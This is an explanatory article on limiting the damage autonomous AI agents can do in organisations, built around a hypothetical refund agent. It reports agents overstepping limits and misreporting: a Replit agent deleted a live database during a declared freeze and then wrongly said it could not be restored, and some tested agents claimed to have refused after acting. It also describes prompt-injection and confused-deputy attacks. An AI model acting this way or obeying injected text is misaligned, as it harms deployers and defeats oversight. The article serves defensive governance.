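# Governing autonomous AI agents in organisations: limiting damage without slowing deployment

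## What an AI agent changes for the organisation that deploys it

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools. It plans and takes actions towards a goal without a person directing each step. Where a chatbot can only draft a reply to an unhappy customer, an agent can read the complaint, look up the order, decide that a refund is due and issue it. The organisation that deploys the agent (the deployer, as distinct from the company that built the model) therefore has to decide how much the agent may do alone.

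Software developers were the first to hand work to AI agents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sampled almost a million actions by its customers' agents for *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Nearly half were in software engineering. Customer service, sales, finance and online retail each accounted for a few percent at most, though the researchers expected agents to spread into fields where mistakes have more serious consequences than a software bug.

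Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent to decide on and pay refunds. The agent pays 2,000 refunds a day at an average of $40, or about $80,000 a day in total. At peak, it pays up to 6 a minute. About 5% of the refunds, or 100 a day, are above $100. The work is routine and the payments are small, but it raises most of the difficulties of governing agents.

### The parts of an agent

A *tool* is any program the model can call to do something beyond producing text, such as a database search, an email account or a payment system. The refund agent needs one tool to look up orders and another to send money. The *harness* is the software that connects the model to its instructions, its tools and the computer on which it acts. A harness alone does not isolate the agent from the rest of that computer. OpenAI warns in *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), its guide for heads of security, that isolation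 depends on where the harness runs and on the controls around it.

A *credential* is what a person or program presents to get into a system, such as a password, a key or a token that expires after a few minutes. It can let the holder do more than they have permission to do. This seldom causes trouble with a human clerk, because a clerk who has the password to the payment system also knows what the job is. With an agent, someone has to spell out the job and enforce its limits.

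*Prompt injection* is text in a document, web page or message that an agent reads and wrongly treats as an instruction. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with five other national cyber agencies, describes a phishing email whose hidden instructions lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware. For the refund agent, the hostile text would probably arrive in a complaint, perhaps as a false statement that a manager has already approved a refund of ten times the purchase price. The attacker doesn't need to steal a password, because the agent makes the payment with its own valid credentials.

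The oldest defence is *least privilege*: giving a person or program only the access its task needs, for only as long as the task lasts. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors want deployers to limit access to specific resources, operations and periods, and to replace long-lived passwords and keys with credentials that expire when the job is complete. One of their examples of excessive access is a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings when it only needs those of the person asking. Under least privilege, a refund agent might be able to refund an order to the card that paid for it, up to the order's price, and do nothing else in the payment system.

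### One invoice, processed three ways

Least privilege, approval limits and code review all long predate agents. OpenAI explains why these controls fit agents badly with a hypothetical example in which an employee, a conventional program and an agent each handle the same invoice. Halfway through the work, a document-signing subscription that invoice processing depends on turns out to be about to lapse.

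| | Employee | Conventional software | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| An approved invoice | Reviews and submits it | Matches it against set rules and processes it | Interprets the request and uses approved tools to process it |
| The lapsing subscription | Recognises a new commitment and escalates | Stops, because its rules do not cover the case | May infer that renewal helps the task, and try to pay |
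| What keeps the work in bounds | An approval policy tied to the person's role | Fixed validation rules | Authority limited to the task, plus an independent approval step |

The agent's attempt to renew could pass every check if the vendor is permitted and the amount is under the transaction limit. But renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. OpenAI's test is whether the renewal is part of the agent's task, and a spending limit cannot determine that.

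Rules for employees rely on judgement. "Raise anything unusual with your manager" works because most people can tell when something is unusual and know they will answer for it if they keep quiet. Rules for conventional software need no judgement from the program because its developers fixed the possible paths in advance, so a reviewer can inspect them before release. An agent chooses its own path as it works, so a reviewer cannot inspect that path beforehand, and it does not judge when to stop reliably enough for a manager to depend on it as they would on an employee. It also works at the speed of software, so it can make many payments based on one misreading before anyone checks.

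Agents sometimes stop to ask for clarification. Anthropic found that Claude Code, its agent for programmers, did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. A deployer would need to rely on the agent stopping at the right moments, but the researchers added that Claude Code may not be doing so.

A second hypothetical case, from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, illustrates the same point with a hostile user. A company gives an agent broad permission to write files so that it can install security patches on every device. A malicious insider asks it to apply the patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, even though the insider is not in the privileged IT group. A technician would probably have asked why anyone wanted the logs deleted, and an ordinary patching program could not have accepted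 the request at all.

### How much agents do alone in late 2026

Figures about how long agents work mix up the time a person needs for a task with the time an agent spends on it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the evaluation group METR, measures a task's difficulty by the hours a skilled person needs for it. Agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than that, so a "four-hour task" is not evidence that an agent ran unwatched for four hours.

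On the difficulty measure, agents progressed quickly during 2026. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports on tasks that OpenAI's own researchers delegated to agents. In October, agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the rise may have come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. Researchers also ran agents in parallel. The average researcher's agents worked 5.7 eight-hour days per calendar day, and for more than two thirds of researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four agents at once.

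A 46% completion rate also means that more than half of those tasks failed or needed help, and results varied widely between tasks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that the same agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks concerned with running models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the companies' internal data with the benchmarks to estimate how long a task can be if an agent is to succeed four times in five. Extrapolating from METR's benchmark gave about 27 hours. OpenAI's figure for real work inside the company was 133 times smaller, or roughly 12 minutes. The smaller number is the better guide for a deployer, because real work is more like OpenAI's messy internal tasks than like a benchmark with automatic scoring. METR's November update supports this. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon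 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models remained weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding, and when METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful.

Anthropic found that Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds without interruption, while the longest 0.1% of stretches lasted more than 45 minutes. New users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. With experience, people moved from checking everything beforehand to stepping in when something looked wrong. Across the wider sample, 73% of actions seemed to have some human involvement and only 0.8% looked irreversible. These figures date from the winter of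 2025–26 and rely on Claude's classifications, so they are a rough baseline for a year in which agents took on much longer tasks.

### Speed and expected loss

The trade-off that worries both security staff and the managers who want agents running sooner fits in one line:

**expected loss per day = actions per day × chance that an action goes wrong × loss when it does**

Suppose one refund in 500 goes wrong and the retailer loses the whole $40 each time. The expected loss is 2,000 × 0.002 × $40, or $160 a day. If the retailer extends the agent to a second country and doubles the number of refunds, the expected loss rises to $320 a day. To bring it back to $160, the retailer must halve either the chance of an error or the loss from each one.

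Faster deployment increases the number of actions agents take, and governance aims to reduce the chance of an error and the damage it does. The two conflict only when a control also delays those actions, as when a clerk reads every refund before the money is sent. If the payment system blocks any refund larger than the price of the order, it limits the loss from an error without delaying legitimate customers. Much of the practical work is finding controls like this and using them before slower ones.

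The formula's weakness is that it measures only average loss. An agent that loses $160 every day has the same expected loss as one that loses nothing for 999 days and $160,000 on the thousandth. A retailer can accept the steady loss as a cost of doing business but find the sudden one very hard to explain. Agents are prone to sudden losses because wording that fools an agent once may well fool it again, and this agent can pay 6 refunds a minute. The organisation therefore also needs to measure the blast radius, which is the harm an agent could still cause with every enforced limit in place.

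### The case for caution and the case against delay

The most authoritative advice to go slowly is the guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate issued in May 2026 with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US National Security Agency and the national cyber centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. These agencies, all from the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing countries, say organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Until security practices, testing methods and standards mature, they want deployers to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all. For example, a retailer could pay many of its refunds using a fixed rule about unopened goods, or remove an unnecessary step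 from the process.

The agencies' first concern is access. An attacker who takes control of an agent can reach everything the agent can, and the audit log will record the activity as that of a trusted agent. The agencies also worry about the agent's own behaviour. An agent told to maximise uptime, for example, might switch off security updates to avoid restarts. Connections between agents add further risk. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a company adds an outside scheduling component to its customer-support agent without a proper review and grants it broad access at start-up. An attacker who compromises that component can use account functions that should have required a fresh check each time, and then moves across to the agents that handle billing and refunds. When several agents have each made part of a decision, investigators may also struggle to establish which one caused an error,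 so it is more urgent to settle beforehand who in the organisation owns the risk.

The agencies consider existing security tests for agents so sensitive to small changes in wording, and so far from real conditions, that reliable validation is close to impossible. If they are right, a deployer cannot reliably estimate the chance that an action goes wrong, so it is sensible to limit the loss. That argument is stronger than the scenarios, which are invented and come with no count of how often such things happen. The agencies also give no figure at which a task stops being low-risk. A single $40 refund is surely low-risk, but an agent that reads customers' records and pays out $80,000 a day may well not be.

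Those who object to this much caution point first to what organisations lose by waiting. Anthropic describes a "deployment overhang", meaning that people allow models less independence than the models can handle. The Rundown AI reports an OpenAI survey of 101 people in which the median respondent would give up 40% of the team's headcount in exchange for three months with the best agents. The choice was hypothetical, and staff at an AI laboratory are not typical, but the answer suggests how much people who use agents all day think they would lose without them. A retailer that waits faces more ordinary losses, in clerks' hours and in longer waits for customers to get their money.

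The other objection, made by OpenAI, is that controls which make legitimate work difficult can push people towards less governed alternatives. An employee who cannot get the approved agent to do the job may paste customer records into a personal AI account, where the employer has set no permissions and keeps no log. Strict limits would then reduce the risk from approved agents but increase a risk that nobody is measuring. This is plausible, but OpenAI offers no data on how often it happens, and both OpenAI and Anthropic earn money when organisations deploy more agents.

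It is also an argument more against clumsy controls than against limits. In the same guide, OpenAI tells security chiefs to require an independent check before an agent sends funds, changes records or contacts customers, and to widen its powers only as evidence accumulates. The six agencies ask for much the same, but they and OpenAI differ on which tasks an agent should have in the meantime. The refund agent, whose small payments add up to a large daily total, falls within that disagreement.

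## How much damage an agent can do, and how to measure it

To estimate the most it could lose in a day, the retailer needs to know what the refund agent can access, what the controls leave exposed, and how far a mistake can go before anyone else has to make a decision. OpenAI has a term for each of these.

An agent's *reachable surface* is the data and systems it can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach, such as outside email addresses. The *effective blast radius*, OpenAI's full term for the blast radius, is the harm that is still possible under enforced limits. The *maximum completed effect* is the most serious outcome the agent can cause before someone or something else must make a separate decision.

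OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Its reachable surface is broad because it can read sensitive records and prepare messages to outsiders. Requiring a person to approve every message leaves the reachable surface unchanged but shrinks the maximum completed effect, because the agent can no longer disclose records by sending a message on its own. The blast radius falls by less than a manager might hope, because the agent has still read the records and may have another permitted way to get them out, such as a web search that includes a customer's name.

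The refund agent's reachable surface includes order records, the payment tool and customers' inboxes. The blast radius shrinks if the payment system blocks refunds above the order's price, but not if the retailer merely tells the agent to be careful with large refunds, because nothing enforces that instruction.

*SoK* (2025), a survey of agents whose permissions exceed the trust they deserve, describes methods that map permissions as a graph and measure an agent's impact by everything it can reach. Simply counting what an agent can reach treats a payment system and a forgotten test page as equally important. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) addresses this problem for agents that repair online services. Its score adds up the services within three connections of the one under repair, weighting each by its traffic and by the estimated chance that the repair degrades it. In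 a pilot study, effects beyond three connections accounted for less than 2% of the degradation. The score helps rank repairs against each other, but it doesn't estimate financial loss.

### Whether anyone can undo it, and how soon anyone notices

Two agents with the same blast radius can cause very different amounts of lasting harm. If an agent mislabels 1,000 orders, staff can correct the labels, but if it emails 1,000 customers' addresses to a stranger, they cannot undo the disclosure. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates the agent's working context, which an operator can always roll back to an earlier point, from the outside world, where only some changes are reversible.

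*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring a previous state exactly. First, the previous state must be fully recorded. Second, whoever is responsible for the action must be able to restore that state without another person's help. Third, no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. A wrong refund fails the second condition. The retailer knows how much it paid and to whom, but it probably needs the customer or a bank to cooperate to get the money back.

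Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents can use into five classes, from R0 for calls that only read to R4 for effects such as deliberate disclosure to outsiders. They put 115 in R4, more than half of the tools that do anything beyond reading. These labels are rough. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance, his ratings matched the draft labels for only 75 of 148 tools, and he rated most of the others higher. Some of the disagreement was about who might have seen a change and who could reverse it, which a deployer would also have to decide. Restoring a backup can also do damage. In the file tests, it erased edits that someone else had made since the copy was saved.

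Time to detection matters because an agent keeps acting until something stops it, and some effects become harder to reverse over time. The agent's own account is an unreliable way to detect problems. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested whether 17 leading models would refrain from acting when they should. In some failures, the agent carried out an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused.

### A ceiling on the loss

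For an agent that spends money, a deployer can calculate the worst case from four numbers:

**largest loss = the smaller of (cap per action × actions per minute × minutes until stopped) and the total budget**

Suppose the retailer starts with generous limits and relies on a member of staff to notice trouble. It then tightens all three limits.

| | Generous limits | Tighter limits |
|---|---|---|
| Cap per refund | $500 | $100 |
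| Refunds per minute | 60 | 10 |
| Minutes until stopped | 30, when a person notices | 5, by an automatic stop |
| Largest loss | $900,000 | $5,000 |

At the $160 a day that ordinary errors cost, $900,000 is about 15 years of them and $5,000 is about a month.

The tighter limits reduce the worst case by a factor of 180, most of it without slowing refunds. At peak, the agent pays 6 refunds a minute, so normal traffic never reaches a limit of 10. The automatic stop doesn't delay anyone either, unless it goes off by mistake. With those two changes and the cap still at $500, the largest loss is $500 × 10 × 5, or $25,000. Lowering the cap to $100 reduces it to $5,000, but about 100 refunds a day are above $100 and would have to wait for approval.

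The rate limit avoids delaying honest customers only while it stays above real demand. If the retailer adds the second country and the peak doubles to 12 a minute, a limit of 10 will hold customers up. Someone has to raise the limit as the business grows, which also increases the damage the agent could do in the worst case.

The daily budget limits losses when detection fails. At $100 a refund and 10 refunds a minute, an agent that nobody stops could pay out $1.44 million in 24 hours. A budget of $100,000 would stop it after 100 minutes at that pace, and still leave room for the usual $80,000 of daily refunds. The budget also limits a thief who stays below the level that sets off the automatic stop. As long as honest refunds continue as usual, the thief could take only about $20,000 a day.

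The ceiling holds only if the limits are enforced. OpenAI advises placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit, so the payment system should enforce the cap and the rate regardless of what the agent has concluded. The limits must also cover all copies of the agent together, because twenty copies that are each allowed 10 payments a minute could make 200. The time taken to stop the agent should be measured up to its last payment, which may come well after someone presses stop. OpenAI warns that a token the agent has already passed to another service may stay valid after the agent's task is ended, and that revoking a credential doesn't halt work already under way. A deployer therefore needs to end the task and revoke the credentials, and to measure how long both take.

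Limits can also let an agent work faster. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes layers of containment, from a sandbox (a sealed-off area of the computer) through network restrictions to rate limits and budgets. Its example is Codex CLI, a coding agent that can run fully automatically because its sandbox limits the damage it can do. The paper also notes that tighter containment reduces what an agent can do. This matters little for a refund agent, which needs few abilities, but an agent that investigates unfamiliar software faults may need far more.

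### Permissions that are dangerous together

A security team usually reviews permissions one at a time. The refund agent needs to read orders to check what a customer bought, and to send messages to tell customers its decision. Each permission looks reasonable alone, but together they let the agent send one customer's address to another person. An attacker could try to trigger this by hiding a prompt injection in a complaint. OpenAI recommends routinely testing such combinations. The work grows quickly with the number of tools, since ten tools make 45 pairs.

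The money formula doesn't cover this kind of harm, but a similar calculation works for the number of records exposed. If the agent can open only the order named in a complaint, 10 lookups a minute for 5 minutes expose at most 50 orders. If it can search the whole database, one query may expose every customer, and neither the rate limit nor the automatic stop helps much. Fast detection prevents further leaks but can't undo earlier ones. The retailer can therefore limit disclosure more by restricting what the agent can read and where it can send messages than by improving its alarms.

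Waghmare and Sufi tested a control aimed at this combination. Once an agent has read data, their guard asks for approval before any action that could send something out, unless the destination is on an approved list. They replayed recorded runs from two existing sets of agent tests. In 29 runs, an attack had succeeded and they could trace it to a particular action. The guard would have asked for approval at that action in all 29 runs, while a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes would have done so in 18. Over 1,209 harmless runs, the guard added only nine approval requests to the 1,895 that the simpler rule made.

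The result is encouraging, but all 11 extra catches came from counting a visit to a web page as a possible leak. Both rules also required approval about 1.6 times per harmless run, which would be far too often for a retailer with 2,000 refunds a day. The approved list was empty in the test, so a retailer that added its customers' registered addresses to the list would probably get fewer requests.

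### Borrowed authority and chains of agents

A *confused deputy* is a trusted program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its own on their behalf. The patching agent that deleted firewall logs for an insider was one. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies give the example of an organisation that lets an agent approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. So that the agent seldom has to wait for permission, the organisation opens its payment software, mailboxes and contract files to it, and checks this access only once, at deployment. Over time, other agents come to rely on its outputs. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and uses them to change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. The organisation detects the attack late because the logs look legitimate.

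The minor tool had the same blast radius as the procurement agent, because anyone who controlled the tool could use the agent's access. A reviewer who looked at the tool alone would have called it low-risk. The scenario also combines a large reachable surface with a long time to detection, the combination that gives the highest loss in the formula. A payment cap and a daily budget would still have limited the theft, because neither depends on knowing who is behind a request, but they would not have prevented or limited the changes to the contracts.

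Errors can pass between agents without any attacker. The agencies describe a system in which one agent fails and produces made-up output, which other agents accept as true. Suppose the retailer adds an agent that inspects photos of damaged goods and reports to the refund agent. If the photo agent starts reporting damage in every photo, the refund agent can follow its rules correctly and still pay thousands of bad claims. Testing the refund agent alone would not reveal the problem.

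*Bounded Agents* (2026) proves that the blast radius can't grow as work passes down a chain of agents if the system enforces certain rules. Each agent may pass on only permissions it already has and a risk budget no larger than its own, and the system must deduct from the budget before every action. But the photo agent still decides who gets paid, even though it has no payment permissions to pass on. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) models agents that influence one another and distinguishes an agent's direct blast radius from its effective one. In its worked example, one agent's effective radius is four times its direct radius. A deployer should therefore also ask who acts on an agent's output.

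### The Replit deletion, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was trying out a coding agent from the software company Replit when it deleted a live database. Fortune (2025) reported that the data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes, and the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval. After the deletion, the agent told him the data could not be restored, but in posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the rollback had worked.

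The freeze was an instruction with nothing to enforce it, so it didn't reduce the blast radius. The agent could still reach the live database, and the maximum completed effect was the loss of everything in it. A rate limit wouldn't have helped, because a deletion like this can take a single command. Protection requires limiting what one action can do or, better, removing access altogether. Replit chose to remove access. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company was introducing automatic separation between development and live databases.

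The lasting damage was much smaller than the maximum completed effect because a working rollback existed. Lemkin almost missed the rollback because he believed the agent. A deployer should test its backups by restoring one before an incident, and should not ask the agent that caused the damage whether they work.

### The Binance theft, October 2026

The theft of $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance is a harder case because people carried it out and used an AI tool for only one step. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the attackers spent five months getting into employees' computers. On 20 October, they used one of those computers and an internal Binance AI tool to reach the systems of two wallet engineers. They found a token there that let them deploy software, according to Radar Digital's summary of the company's preliminary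 report, *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026). Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script that reached the service that signs Binance's transactions.

That service then became a confused deputy. *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) points out that Binance's own systems signed every transaction the attackers wrote, without anyone stealing its keys.

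It is hard to tell how much the AI tool contributed. Ori Segal, a security executive interviewed for The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, considers the victim's own AI the only new element in the attack. The other steps, including the use of an overly broad deployment permission, did not require AI. Segal is probably right that narrower permissions would have mattered more than anything specific to AI. Even so, a review of an AI tool has to cover the credentials the tool can lead to. Here the tool directly gave access only to two engineers' systems, but the token there made that access more serious.

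The events of 29 October also show that stopping an attack can take much longer than noticing it. The attackers moved 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP between 20:05 and 20:09 UTC. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that they took almost $400 million in the first transactions, and another $1.4 billion in bitcoin after Binance had begun to investigate. Binance suspended withdrawals, but the attackers had created authorisations that worked outside the normal withdrawal system, and staff had to invent a way to revoke them during the attack. The last unauthorised transfer came at 23:56, almost four hours after the first.

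Donnelly estimates that most of the money left in about 20 minutes. That was too fast for a team still working out its procedure to save it. A hard limit on how much the signing service would sign per hour might have saved it, but the signing service itself would have had to enforce the limit, because the attackers bypassed the withdrawal system.

How much Binance could recover depended on what the thieves had taken, because only some digital currencies have an issuer that can freeze them. *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Tether and Circle, which are both issuers, froze more than $2.3 billion within an hour of the alarm. By early November, about $2.85 billion had been frozen or intercepted, though some of it may not have gone back to Binance. Donnelly put the amount held in assets that nobody can freeze at $3.33 billion. A deployer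 can apply the same reasoning to smaller sums. Store credit is easier to cancel than a card refund, so an agent that pays in store credit can safely have a higher cap.

### Whether an unlikely worst case should count

A manager could fairly object that these measures ignore likelihood. An agent that goes badly wrong once a month can have the same blast radius as one that does so once a century. If the retailer plans only for the worst case, it may spend heavily on guarding against unlikely failures and turn down work that would be profitable on average. Banks don't set aside the full value of every loan, because most borrowers repay.

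*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses the comparison with bank loans to estimate expected harm as the probability of a harmful action, times its severity, times the blast radius. The probability grows with the number of steps an agent takes before anyone reviews its work. If each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm, there is about a 10% chance of at least one harmful action in 100 steps and about 18% in 200.

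The 1 in 1,000 failure rate is hard to estimate. The same paper notes that harmful actions are rare, so there is little data on them, and that attackers work to make past estimates wrong. Suppose the retailer checks 2,000 refunds and finds no serious failure. The true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 1 in 700, or three serious failures a day. Even that figure assumes that future complaints will resemble the ones checked, and they won't if someone finds wording that fools the agent and uses it.

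Some organisations may prefer a rating to a probability. *Recursive Governance* (2026) scores an agent's impact from 1 to 10 by the greatest harm it could do, and separately scores its autonomy from 1 to 5. The business owner sets the impact score and the chief risk officer countersigns it. The autonomy score at least distinguishes an agent whose every action a person approves from one that nobody watches. But the ratings still rest on judgement, and a finance director can't tell from them whether an impact score of 7 means $5,000 or $900,000.

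The objection is right about limits that slow the work, because a deployer can't tell whether they are worth the delay without some idea of how often they would prevent a loss. It is much weaker against limits that cause almost no delay. The retailer can adopt the rate limit and the automatic stop without estimating any probability. But it has to estimate one, however roughly, to choose between a $100 cap and a $500 cap, because the lower cap keeps about 100 customers a day waiting.

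## Secure by default: making the safe setting the one people get without choosing

The rate limit and the automatic stop protect the retailer only if somebody turns them on. Somebody probably will for a single refund agent, but if ten teams build fifty agents between them, at least one team is likely to forget, so an agent's default settings matter a lot.

Suppose the retailer buys a payment tool for its agents. If the tool can only send money to the card used for the order, it is *secure by design* against diverted refunds, because the protection is built into its architecture. If the tool can pay other cards but arrives with that function turned off, it is *secure by default*, meaning that the safe settings apply unless someone deliberately changes them. If the function is on and the manual explains how to turn it off, the supplier has left *secure configuration* to the customer.

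Safety by design is the hardest to undo but also the least flexible. The retailer, for example, could not refund a customer who had closed the original card account. A safe default lets a team make that exception, but only as a deliberate choice.

### From fail-safe defaults to loosening guides

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of *fail-safe defaults*, which is that a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it. They argued that this makes designers' mistakes safer and easier to notice. If a designer forgets to permit something legitimate, a user complains and someone fixes it. But if the system allows everything except what is on a list, a dangerous action left off the list is allowed and nobody complains.

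The same is true of the refund agent. Customers will tell the retailer within a day if it forgot to permit refunds as store credit, but it may not discover that it forgot to forbid refunds as gift cards until someone has taken a lot of them.

In 2023, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partner agencies in several countries applied this idea to software companies in *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*. Many suppliers published "hardening guides", which list the settings a customer should tighten after buying a product. The agencies wanted suppliers to ship the tight settings at no extra charge and instead publish "loosening guides" that explain the risk of relaxing each one. This moves the work from thousands of customers to one supplier, which knows the product better. An organisation that deploys agents is both a customer and a supplier, because it buys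 models and tools and provides agents to its own teams.

### Amazon's storage buckets

Customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, keep files in containers called buckets, and a wrong setting can open a bucket to anyone on the internet. AWS's *Advanced Notice* (2022) announced that all new buckets would block public access by default from April 2023. AWS made the change in every region between 5 April and the end of that month (AWS, 2023). A customer who wants a public bucket, perhaps for a website's pictures, can still turn the block off.

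Buckets created by hand in the web console had blocked public access by default since 2018. The 2023 change extended this to buckets created by programs and scripts. A retailer could easily make the same mistake with agents by making safe settings the default in the form staff fill in but not in the interface a script uses to create twenty agents at once.

The change seems to have helped, though its effect is hard to isolate. *State of Cloud Security*, published by Datadog, which sells monitoring software, found that the share of buckets covered by a public access block rose from 73% to 79% in a year. Datadog attributed the rise to the new default and to wider awareness of the problem. AWS didn't change existing buckets, and Datadog (2025) later found that adoption of the blocks was levelling off. A new default doesn't fix old systems, so the retailer would still have to find its older agents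 and move them to the new settings.

### Five defaults for agents

The six national cyber agencies and OpenAI recommend many controls. Five of these controls are sensible defaults for almost any agent, and most of the five take little or no time once they are in place.

An agent should have its own identity. If it works through an employee's account, nobody can tell its actions from the employee's in the log, and the retailer cannot block the agent without blocking the employee too. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want each agent to have its own cryptographic keys and an entry in a register of approved agents. Other systems should refuse any agent that isn't in the register. OpenAI also proposes recording which task the agent is doing and for whom, so that an investigator can see who authorised its actions.

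Credentials should be short-lived and tied to one task. In OpenAI's description, a request creates a task token that records who asked, for what purpose and within what limits. The agent's software then exchanges this token for a narrower credential that works for one system and one kind of action. For the refund agent, each complaint could produce a credential that expires after five minutes and only allows the agent to read and refund one order, so a thief could do little with it. A separate service should hold any longer-lived passwords or keys to keep them out of the text the model reads.

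Common practice falls well short of this. KBI.Media's *Datadog's 2025 State of Cloud Security Report Reveals Increased Data Perimeters Adoption* (2025) reported that 59% of user identities in AWS's access system had a key more than a year old. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) warns that cloud AI services have added new types of long-lived keys. Keys that never expire are convenient for teams building agents, which is a good reason not to leave the choice to each team.

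An agent should be able to use only the tools on an approved list. The six agencies want the list to specify versions as well as names. Attackers publish malicious tools under names that resemble legitimate ones, and agents choose a tool more often if its description is persuasive. OpenAI points out that an update may give an approved read-only connection the ability to write, and advises blocking the new function until the tool's owner has reviewed it.

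Some evidence supports restricting an agent's tools. AgentDojo is a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks in which text planted in emails and files is meant to divert the agent. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculated results for 76 of these tasks from published logs. Attacks succeeded 45.7% of the time against an undefended agent and 6.5% of the time when the agent could use only the tools a model had picked out for the task. The agent completed about as many normal tasks with the restriction (69.7%) as without it (67.1%).

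The agent in that test used a model from May 2024, and the attacks weren't designed to get around the restriction. The tool list was also specific to each task, so a fixed list for the whole agent would probably block fewer attacks. A refund agent needs its payment tool, so no list would block an attack that needs only that tool.

An agent should run on an isolated machine that can reach only the network addresses it needs. For the refund agent, these are those of the order database, the payment system and the mail server. The six agencies also advise denying agents write access to logs, which would have stopped the patching agent from deleting the firewall logs. Isolation rarely slows an agent with a narrow job, but it can hinder one that has to install software or search the web.

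Some suppliers still leave isolation to the customer. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* reports that OpenClaw, a widely used agent that people run on their own computers, executes its tools in sealed-off containers only if the user turns this setting on. OpenClaw's documentation also warns that the containers are not a perfect barrier.

Finally, an agent should stop and pass the case to a person when it is uncertain. This is the weakest of the five defaults if the model has to recognise its own uncertainty, because leading models often act when they should hold back. The six agencies say that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when a person's approval is necessary. The retailer can therefore rely on events that ordinary software detects, and send the case to a clerk if the payment system refuses a refund or the agent calls a tool that isn't on its list. Some customers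 will wait longer, but only those whose cases have already run into a limit.

OpenAI gives an example of these defaults working together. A developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and the code contains hidden instructions to install an unapproved component and disable a security test. The agent may accept these instructions, but the repository's rules block both changes. Its credentials let it propose a fix but not put one into production. The agent may still waste time or propose a bad change, which the developer can reject.

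### Internal platforms

An internal platform is a set of ready-made services that a company's engineers maintain for its other teams. With a platform for agents, a team would state its agent's purpose and the data and tools it needs. The platform would then create the agent's identity, issue its credentials, limit it to the listed tools, start its isolated machine and set its spending and rate limits.

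Secure default settings can make the safe route the quickest one. Security staff review the platform thoroughly once, and after that they review only the agents that depart from its standard settings. A team can still build its own arrangement, but it has to wait for a security review that it would skip by accepting the standard settings.

The Brazilian bank Bradesco has a simple version of this, a decision tree built by its chief data officer, Rafael Cavalcanti (Markovic, 2026, *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance*). Its questions are whether a project uses personal data, whether it runs live or in batches, and whether a person must stay involved. Each combination of answers leads to a risk level and a fixed set of controls, so teams don't have to negotiate controls from scratch.

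The evidence that platforms save time is thin. Markovic's article summarises an AWS report based on interviews with 154 executives. Some of their organisations still used review processes designed for six-month IT programmes, and the report's example is a two-week experiment that waits a month for approval. A platform that removed the wait would cut the total from about six weeks to two, but this is an illustration rather than a measured saving. IBM's *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026) argues that companies must build limits into their systems because people can't approve thousands of decisions a day. Both companies sell the technology that such platforms run on.

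A platform also takes time to build, and a retailer with only one refund agent would probably spend longer building it than waiting for one review. The platform becomes more worthwhile with each further agent. If its standard credentials are too broad, though, every agent built on it has the same weakness, so the review of the platform needs to be stricter than any of the reviews it replaces.

Even a good platform needs an automatic check for permissions that are dangerous together, like the refund agent's access to orders and its ability to send messages.

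### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simple check. It concerns three properties:

- **A:** the agent processes untrustworthy input, such as emails from strangers.
- **B:** the agent has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** the agent can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Under the rule, an agent may have at most two of these in one session. A session lasts until the agent restarts without the text it has read so far. An agent that needs all three should not work autonomously. A person must approve its actions, or the deployer must check them in some other reliable way.

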